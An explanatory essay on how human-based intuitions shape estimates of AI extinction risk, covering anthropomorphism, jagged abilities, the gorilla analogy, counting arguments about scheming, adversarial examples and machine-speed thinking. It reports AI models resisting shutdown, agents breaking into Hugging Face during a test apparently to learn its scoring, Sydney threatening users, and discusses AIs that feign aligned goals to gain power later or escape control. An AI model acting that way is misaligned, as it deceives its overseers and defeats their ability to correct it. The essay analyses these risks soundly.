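How dangerous it is for an AI's values to differ slightly from human ones depends on what kind of AI people build. If an AI pursues its own long-term goals with unlimited power, small differences could be disastrous, and Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument. They are less dangerous in an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to grab power. Even so, a capable system that cannot lie may find another way to reach its goal, and strange motives make it harder to predict which way it will find. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people, and would do so only to reach a safer arrangement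 quickly.

Carlsmith also accuses some worried observers of counting evidence on one side only. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023, they took this as a sign that alignment is hard. But they did not treat the rarity of such episodes afterwards as a sign that it is easier than they had feared. Both failures and successes should count as evidence. This applies to optimists too, who have had more failures to learn from since Carlsmith wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, a motive familiar to ambitious students and distinct from hatred or a love of power.

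If training on human text does shape motives, some predictions based on human psychology are more than projection. Those predictions need not be comforting, since human writing is full of deceit and ambition as well as kindness. Carlsmith mentions an intrinsic drive towards power or survival as one possible explanation for experiments in which models resisted shutdown. He also points out that the classic argument for AI takeover applies even to a system with ideal human ethics, which, on that argument, would find a virtuous way to take over. Human-likeness alone is therefore not enough to conclude that extinction is more or less likely. Experiments could test how far the likeness extends, for example by training a model in one set of situations and observing it in another.

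### Uneven abilities and the human standard

People also judge AI's abilities by human standards. In humans, mental abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can prove new theorems can nearly always follow a simple request and load a washing machine, so when a person fails at something easy, that is good evidence that they can't do harder things. The same inference is unreliable for current AI, which can fail at easy tasks and still do some harder ones.

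In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although a mathematician working on the problem disputes the credit for the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Yet none of the six recent models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard that Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, expects of its employees. The tasks came from Epoch's daily work, and the models included GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first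 attempts and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

An earlier round of the test had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in such work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often base the difficulty on what earlier AIs could do instead of on human performance. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Mathematics suits AI partly because it is easy to grade. A computer can check a proof, whereas judging a research plan takes an experienced person.

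Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "jagged" means that the model is much better at some tasks than others. Mowshowitz also complained, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The unevenness is greater in robotics. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed five dishes in all.

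The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. People accept that a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject, but when a language model fails, researchers tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks side factors that can hide an ability. It is one of two mistakes they identify, and either can lie behind the conclusion that a system unable to do laundry cannot threaten humanity.

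A team led by Lakretz found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in long sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. More computation can also improve a model's answer. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more steps.

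Something similar happened in robotics. The company Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra, or a closely related model, use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. The same model succeeded in 10 of 10 with new control software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

"Mechanistic chauvinism", the other mistake, means dismissing a success because the system achieved it in an unhuman way. A model that has learned a general method that works on new sums can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums cannot, since it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table. An unhuman method is also no reason to judge a system less dangerous, because a flaw in a bank's software is equally useful to an attacker however the attacker found it.

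Millière and Rathkopf warn that models can also succeed for the wrong reasons, and they do not claim that every model that fails a task has the ability it seems to lack. They want researchers to settle each case by experiment, including by examining the model's internal workings. Epoch's results are good evidence that the models could not yet replace its staff. The results are hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test, because gathering context and checking one's own work are part of the job.

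How much an AI's weaknesses limit extinction risk depends on which abilities a particular route to extinction would require. An AI that meant to survive without people would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, so clumsy robots are an obstacle to that plan for now. They are much less of an obstacle to a system that does its damage through computer networks or persuades people to act for it. Judging an AI by human standards can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. A person who solved the Navier–Stokes problem would probably be able to plan a complicated project and notice a bad first draft, and someone who assumes the same of an AI will overestimate what it could carry out alone.

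### Whether seeing a mind in AI makes it seem more dangerous

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually ask about two qualities, agency (the ability to make plans and carry them out) and experience (the ability to have sensations and emotions). An early study by Gray and colleagues, summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), found that people placed a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but rated its experience about as low as a dead person's. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains this difference by saying that people expect machines to calculate and carry out tasks, as they are built to do, but regard feeling as distinctively human.

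If perceiving a mind in AI strongly affected how much people fear it, small changes in how a writer describes a system could greatly change their estimates of extinction risk. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, stopped its calculations and decided to read about wind. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could not do or feel such things. Everyone then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements that AI in general may be harmful, for example to future generations.

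The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The values for the last two experiments are approximate, converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
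| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | About 0.24 | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | About 0.11 | None detected |

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem slightly more harmful in every experiment. In the first, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but raised perceived harm by only about half a point on the seven-point scale. The effect on perceived harm was smallest in the largest experiment. Autonomy never changed support for banning advanced forms of AI. Sentience raised that support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

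Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because readers assumed that a feeling machine would also act on its own. Consistent with this, readers rated the sentient Corion much higher for autonomy (d = 1.64), although the text had described only its feelings. The later experiments specified sentience and autonomy separately, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. However, ChatGPT had come out before the third experiment and may have changed how people thought about AI.

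These results are only indirect evidence about extinction. The statements about harm could cover lost jobs as well as human deaths, and nobody gave a probability. Corion was also an unthreatening example, and a description of a far more powerful system might have a larger effect. All the participants read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which may have led some to sympathise with it and others to imagine that it held a grudge.

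Perceiving a mind in AI can also make people less cautious. In an experiment from the study of overtrust mentioned earlier, participants identified threats and decided whether to kill, with advice from a robot. The robot influenced their decisions, especially those of participants who considered it intelligent. People may trust a current AI assistant more because it seems intelligent, though the same impression makes a future superintelligence frightening.

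### Gorillas and the "second species"

The best-known comparison between humans and superintelligence uses gorillas, which are much stronger than people but whose survival now depends more on human decisions than on anything they do. The comparison doesn't rely on AI hating people or being conscious. Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more general version, the "second species" argument, which holds that if people build something that surpasses them in the abilities that let them control the world, humans may become the second most powerful species on Earth.

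The comparison with gorillas shows that one kind of creature can lose control of its future to a more intelligent kind that bears it no ill will. People drove gorillas towards extinction mainly by clearing forests, hunting for meat and spreading disease. Anyone who thinks AI could be dangerous only if it hated humanity has to explain why the gorillas' case is different.

The gorilla comparison needs several more assumptions to work as a forecast. Ngo broke the argument into separate claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will therefore gain control. The comparison illustrates only the last claim. Unlike AI developers, gorillas did not design humans, choose what they learned or test them before release. The word "species" also suggests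 a group with common interests, whereas AI systems belong to rival companies and might work against each other.

Intelligence alone does not explain human dominance. People had roughly modern brains for more than a hundred thousand years before they endangered gorillas, and a single unarmed human could not overpower one. Humans became dominant through large numbers, cooperation and knowledge that accumulated over generations. This weakens the idea that one clever machine would automatically dominate. It does not make AI look safe, however, because developers can copy a system thousands of times and set the copies to work together.

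The gorilla analogy also fits loss of control better than extinction. Gorillas are still alive, and mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because people protect them. The conclusion depends largely on which animal is chosen. A pessimist could choose the dodo, which died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius, and an optimist could choose the dog. Each animal's fate also depended on human desires and affections, so using it to predict how an AI would treat people attributes human motives to the AI. The hope that a superintelligence would protect humanity depends on this assumption as much as the fear that it would destroy humanity's habitat.

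## Picturing many-dimensional problems in three dimensions

When Yudkowsky says that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, he means "space" in a mathematical sense. A space has one dimension for each number needed to specify a point in it. A position in a room takes three numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072, because every pixel needs a value for red, green and blue, so the picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small language model has tens of millions of weights.

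Minds and goals can be points too, but only after someone decides what to measure. A mind's coordinates might be its scores on different tasks, and a goal's might be how strongly it favours or opposes each possible outcome. Nobody knows the right set of measurements, and each one adds a dimension.

### Where spatial intuition goes wrong

Nobody can picture 3,072 directions all at right angles to each other. People picture a ball or a map instead, and may assume that many-dimensional spaces behave the same way. In *We're not as 3-Dimensional as We Think*, the blogger silentbob (2024) argued that even three dimensions overwhelm most people. Two eyes give a flat image with a depth for each point and don't show the inside of things, which is why people usually look at brain scans one slice at a time.

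In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. If an orange's peel takes up the outer 5% of its radius, the flesh is a ball with 95% of the full radius. The flesh's share of the volume is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of dimensions. In three dimensions that is 0.95³, or 86%, which leaves 14% for the peel. In 100 dimensions it is only 0.6%, which leaves more than 99% for the peel.

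Directions in many dimensions are also counterintuitive, because two chosen at random are usually almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If we take one direction as an axis and choose another at random, the cosine is the second direction's coordinate along that axis. In d dimensions, a direction of length 1 has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is close to 0 when d is large.

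| Dimensions | Share of volume in the outer 5% of the radius | Typical size of the cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.58 | 55° |
| 10 | 40% | 0.32 | 72° |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.10 | 84° |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 0.01 | 89.4° |

Someone who pictures human and AI goals as two arrows on a page will expect them to have a fair chance of pointing in roughly the same direction and a fair chance of pointing in roughly opposite directions. If goals were random directions in 10,000 dimensions, both outcomes would be extremely rare, and nearly every AI would be indifferent to what people want. That resembles Yudkowsky's fear of an AI that kills people without hating them. But the geometry is not evidence that an AI's goals are random directions.

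No published experiment appears to show that poor spatial intuition changes anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Researchers could test this fairly simply by teaching one randomly chosen group about high-dimensional spaces and another some unrelated mathematics, then asking both for a probability of extinction in the same format. It isn't obvious which group would be more worried. Poor intuition also can't explain the whole dispute, since Hinton and LeCun have both worked with high-dimensional networks for decades and still disagree about the danger.

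### Intelligence as a ladder

People often go further and reduce intelligence to one dimension, a ladder with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence far above them. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected that no such ladder exists. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that expecting an AI takeover is closer to religious belief than to forecasting.

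Kelly is right that many dimensions make ranking difficult. If minds had ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would beat the other at all ten would be 1 in 512. But the abilities that AI developers test are closely related. Researchers have measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models, then the next best. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), one combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared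 with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people.

A ladder is therefore a reasonable summary of how language models compare with one another on these tests. The pattern may partly reflect the choice of tests, since many benchmarks measure much the same thing. When the last of these studies looked at a wider set of tests, scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. The figures also don't compare models with people. If each new model beats the previous one at every task, the models form a ladder, but each can still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

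The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in November 2025 about a popular drawing that showed human and AI abilities as shapes on a flat page. Tao thought the drawing improved on the ladder but was still badly oversimplified, because the space of cognitive tasks has a huge number of dimensions. Tao wrote that AI tools already beat human experts in many directions, but that these directions were still sparse. Human ability is also spiky, so a smooth disc misrepresents it. Tao added that a team can cover far more of the space than any one member, especially if the members' strengths lie in different directions, but that a badly chosen team may achieve the stated goal with unwanted side effects.

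None of this makes AI safe, because an AI could defeat people while remaining worse than them at most things, if it was good enough at the few that decided the outcome. Tractors can't jump fences or find their own food, but they replaced farm horses because they were better at the work farmers needed. Tao's remark about teams also applies to groups of AI systems, which could cover one another's weaknesses, and to people who use AI tools to defend themselves. Kelly also claimed that no general-purpose mind could match specialised ones, which looks less plausible now that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can both solve very hard mathematics problems and control robot arms.

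The ladder can mislead in either direction, because it encourages people to judge all of an AI's abilities from a single failure or success.

### The counting argument

The case that advanced AI will cause extinction uses the space of possible minds in what critics call a counting argument. On this argument, only a tiny share of the goals a superintelligent AI could have would leave people alive. Unless training strongly favours that share, the AI's goals will probably fall outside it, and everyone will die.

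The arithmetic of the orange shows how the share of safe goals could be tiny. Suppose a goal has 100 independent features, and people survive only if each feature falls within the safe 95% of its range. Only 0.6% of goals are then safe, although no single feature looks very dangerous. This result depends on the features being independent. If they came in ten groups, and all the features in a group were always safe or unsafe together, 60% of goals would be safe. If all 100 features went together, 95% would be. A reliable training process would also change the answer. If it got each of the 100 independent features right with 99.99% probability, the result would be safe 99% of the time, however small the safe region was.

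People can draw different conclusions from the same picture of a vast space of possible minds. Kelly also put the human mind in a corner of that space, but inferred that AI would be different from people rather than superior to them.

#### How to measure the space

The share of a space that a region takes up depends on how one measures the space. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle. Choosing the two end points at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing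 the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4. Each method treats all its options equally, so the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen.

In two dimensions the answers differ by a factor of two at most, but in many dimensions they can differ far more. Suppose goals are points in a ball, and the safe ones lie within half its radius of the centre. Half of all goals are safe if every distance from the centre is equally likely, but if equal volumes are equally likely, the safe share in 100 dimensions is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million trillion trillion. An estimate of the safe share is therefore almost uninformative without an explanation of how it was measured.

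A commenter on the post answered that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space unless someone deliberately built friendliness into the measure. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness, and gave an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common, because evolution does not choose DNA at random. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said it provides less the more the imagined space differs from how developers actually train AI.

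#### Whether training chooses at random

The best-known criticism of the counting argument is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by two AI researchers, Belrose and Pope (2024). They criticize a version about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. According to this version, many different goals could lead an AI to scheme and few would make it honestly helpful, so training will probably produce a schemer.

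Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Nearly all the assignments that get the 992 examples right are wrong almost everywhere else. If training picked one of these assignments at random, the network would almost never add other numbers correctly, but networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

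Bad networks also exist in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These were often close to good networks in the space of weights. Ordinary training passed among the bad networks and arrived at one that got 98.5% of new examples right. SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for nature to have found them. Evolution found them by keeping what worked and building on it.

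Defenders of the counting argument say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that they should have counted networks or programs instead of the answers these give. Many networks can carry out a simple rule such as addition, because it leaves most of their weights free to vary, but far fewer can store a huge list of arbitrary answers, which uses up the weights. Someone who counts networks would therefore expect them to learn to add.

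Recent measurements support this correction. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly chosen weights would reproduce the behaviour of a small trained language model. The chance was one in a number with 360 million zeros, so training is nothing like a blind draw from all possible networks. But they also found that networks which had only memorised their examples occupied less of the space than networks that handled new ones well. Belrose rejects the counting argument about scheming, yet this finding is evidence that the right kind of counting can predict what networks learn.

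Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared a random choice with real training more directly. They estimated how well a typical network would classify new images if it had classified every training image correctly. They then trained the same kinds of network by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical network in their basic design recognised 28.5% of new digits and the trained one 58.7%. With 600, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed as the data grew, though not at every step. Training therefore did better than a random choice even among networks that fit the data, but with more data a random choice did much better than a count of possible answers would suggest. These networks were very small, each weight could take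 only two values, and we can infer little from digit recognition about what a planning AI would pursue.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the counting argument about goals still holds after the correction. A network that has not learned to add will get sums wrong in training, and training will change it. But a highly capable AI with almost any goal would give the right answers in training, because doing so would help it gain power later. Training then could not distinguish a helpful AI from one that secretly had other goals, and far more possible goals would produce the second kind of AI. Byrnes conceded that this applies only to an AI that already understands its situation and can plan a long deception. If such scheming were ruled out for other reasons, counting would provide negligible evidence of doom.

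In that case the dispute depends on whether AIs learn acceptable goals before they learn to deceive. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives each side some support. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, which was the wrong goal. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem, but that worked because the researchers knew what had gone wrong and the AI wasn't hiding anything.

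Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", which is much more confident than their main argument allows. Refuting one argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but does not show that it is nearly impossible. They also give some direct reasons to think scheming is unlikely. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must suddenly behave differently when it notices that it can escape. But they only sketch these reasons, and an AI could also endanger people without scheming.

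#### Whether real minds fill the space

Optimists also point out that things in a high-dimensional space can be concentrated in a small part of it. Nearly every possible picture made of 3,072 numbers looks like static, while real photographs occupy a thin, twisted region that could be described with far fewer numbers. If all practical ways of building an AI lead to a similarly thin region, the size of the whole space is little help in predicting where AIs will end up.

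Some evidence suggests that AI systems do cluster in this way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) compared about 500 image models and 50 language models trained on different data, and found that models of the same design differed mainly along a small number of shared directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions in 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and found that a few dimensions described most of the differences in the models' internal activity. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles like a helpful assistant, and it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, pushing a model toward the assistant end made it more agreeable even before developers had trained it to be an assistant, so the pattern seems to come from human text.

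These results weaken the assumption that a goal can go wrong in 100 or 10,000 independent ways, but they do not show that the few remaining dimensions are safe. If AI minds differed in only 40 ways, and humans were alike in 37 of them, humans would still occupy a thin slice of the space. The researchers also chose the 275 roles themselves. A model's ability to play human characters may not reveal what a much more capable system would do without an assigned role.

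The counting argument is a good answer to the assumption that an intelligent machine will share human goals by default. But it cannot show how likely extinction is, because that depends almost entirely on what training selects for.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a concept

The dangers of high-dimensional spaces are easiest to see in image recognition. Slightly altered pictures, called adversarial examples, can fool image classifiers. To make one, an attacker works out which way to nudge each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then nudges all of them at once.

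The number of dimensions matters because small changes add up. In a simplified case, a network scores a picture by adding some pixel values and subtracting others, and an attacker may change each value by at most 3% of its range. With three values, the attacker can move the score by about 0.09. With 3,072, the attacker can move it by about 92. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 2, so a network can be robust to random noise but still vulnerable to noise chosen by an attacker.

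Testing may not reveal the weakness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere. Someone picturing two ordinary spheres would assume that 10 million random points had covered every part of the surface.

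The essay relates this to alignment. Suppose an AI has learned to judge whether a plan is good for people, and is right about almost every plan that people would think of. If a powerful system searches for the plan with the highest score, it may find one that scores well only because of an error in the judgement. Such an error is harmless when a classifier mistakes static for a cat, but it might do harm if a superintelligence made a similar one about human welfare.

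Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much a network's concepts differ from human ones. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in. Their measure, the participation ratio, equals k when a set of images varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For a standard network, the "cat" images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs from the same categories varied in about 10. Another method gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs.

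A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, which would explain why any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network labels a cat. If so, networks that resist attacks better should have concepts with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most resistant networks had concepts of about 250 dimensions, and most of the images in these concepts still looked like noise to people. A few, from the concepts with the fewest dimensions, were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

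The contrast between 3,060 and 10 is much less secure than this trend. Photographs of cats are only some of the images that people would call cats. A photograph of a cat with faint speckle added still shows a cat, so by that standard the human concept also extends in every direction. A blogger who tried the measurements got about 250 for the human concept by adding noise that left the subject recognisable. Starting the search from a plain colour instead of random noise reduced the network's figure to about 3. Neither number is likely to be a true size, but they show how much the result depends on the procedure. Salvatore and colleagues found that a string of nonsense letters produced as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. This suggests the measure may describe the network or the method more than any particular concept.

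A set's number of dimensions is also different from its volume. A set can come close to every point in a space and still fill very little of it, like a tangle of thin threads running all through a room. The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence is much stronger that a network can be highly confident about images that mean nothing to a person.

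People have similar weaknesses, though these are harder to find. Gaziv and colleagues, whose work the 2024 essay also describes, trained networks to resist small changes to pictures, then looked for larger changes that would still fool them. These larger changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, but they also altered what people saw when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Training the networks to resist small changes had made their errors more like those of people.

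Researchers have long disagreed about whether such training can go far enough. In 2018, Yudkowsky expected that networks would always keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, while Christiano thought that larger networks and more data would probably remove them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* leaned towards Christiano's view in light of the result from Gaziv and colleagues. But one of the most resistant networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined two years later still classified only 71% of small pictures correctly under attack. An attacker far more intelligent than today's researchers would presumably find more of its errors.

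## Judging fast change by human time

People get their sense of how long things take from human life. A committee needs weeks to agree on a plan, and a scientist needs years to master a field. Someone who expects AI to take as long may assume there will always be time to notice a dangerous system and switch it off. They may also expect AI to improve at a steady rate, or give the danger little thought because it seems decades away.

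### Thinking at machine speed

For about twelve years, Andrew Critch explained the danger of AI to people who kept asking for a single story of how it could go wrong. Whenever he told one, they thought of a way to prevent that disaster and stopped worrying. Critch began showing them a slow-motion film instead, shot from a train arriving at a station, in which the people on the platform look almost like statues. He then asked his listeners to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people, so that one calendar year gave them 10 million years of experience. People would seem nearly motionless to such systems, which Critch argued might give them no more consideration than people give plants and insects.

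Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the film to roughly half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend much longer thinking up dangers on their own. This informal impression suggests only that the film is persuasive.

The figure of 10 million comes from comparing a computer chip, which runs about a billion cycles a second, with a brain cell, which can send roughly 100 signals a second. But an AI model needs a vast number of operations to produce each word, so it thinks far more slowly than its chips switch. Some readers who discussed the argument found a factor of 100 much more plausible. Current systems may already be close to that on some tasks. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company estimates that a language model can do a week's research in half an hour. If a week means 40 working hours, the model is 80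 times faster.

| Speed compared with a person | Thinking time in one hour | Thinking time in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | About 4 days | About 3 months |
| 10,000 times | About 14 months | About 27 years |
| 10 million times | About 1,100 years | About 27,000 years |

If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a human, a government that took a weekend to respond would give it the equivalent of about 55 years to think. Developers can also get more thinking done by running many copies of an AI. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time in total. That is not equivalent to one mathematician thinking for a century, because some steps depend on the results of others.

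The main objection to Critch's argument is that faster thought doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Growing cells and building a factory still take time. Suppose a person spends 100 days on a project, 80 of them thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in under 12 minutes, but the project would still take 20 days, making it only five times faster overall, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. One reader added that moving a machine 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, so an AI that seized a military drone could not fly it as fast as it thinks. An AI that needs a person's help also has to wait for an answer.

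Critch's defenders replied that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention, and could choose plans that involve little waiting. If human approval slows a system down, companies that let their AIs act without it will have an advantage, so competition may remove some of the limits. One defender compared being 100 times slower than an opponent to fighting a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

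Slow construction would delay an AI that needed its own power stations and chip factories, but an attack through computer networks could be over before people had discussed how to respond. People who judge by human time may underestimate the danger of such an attack. Those who have just watched the film may instead forget how long the construction would take. The film also encourages anthropomorphism, because viewers are likely to picture a sped-up human.

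### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. People tend to underestimate such growth. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes this as a tendency to treat an exponential curve as a straight line.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every nine months. In six years it will double eight times, reaching 256 times its starting value. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first nine months and expects it to gain another 1 every nine months will predict a value of 9 after six years. After a year and a half, their forecast is 3 and the true value is 4, so they have little early sign of how wrong the forecast will be.

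In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Growth at the same rate would have taken it to about 22,000, but 90% of participants guessed less than half of that. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the formula that fitted people's guesses. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it with a factor of αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so the index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Someone with a β of 0.2 would continue it by a factor of about 1.2 a year and guess roughly 400.

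As the title of that later study indicates, giving people more of the series did not help. Timmers and Wagenaar got considerably better answers in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* by presenting the growth as a decreasing series, which is like giving land per person instead of people per square kilometre.

One weakness of these experiments is that a list of five numbers doesn't show that pollution must keep growing at the same rate, so a participant who expected the government to step in might have guessed low without making a mistake. Later researchers avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021) asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, about a disease with 974 cases. They told some participants that cases were growing by 26% a day and asked them to estimate,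 without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess in this group was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600, so the median guess was far closer to linear growth than to the correct answer.

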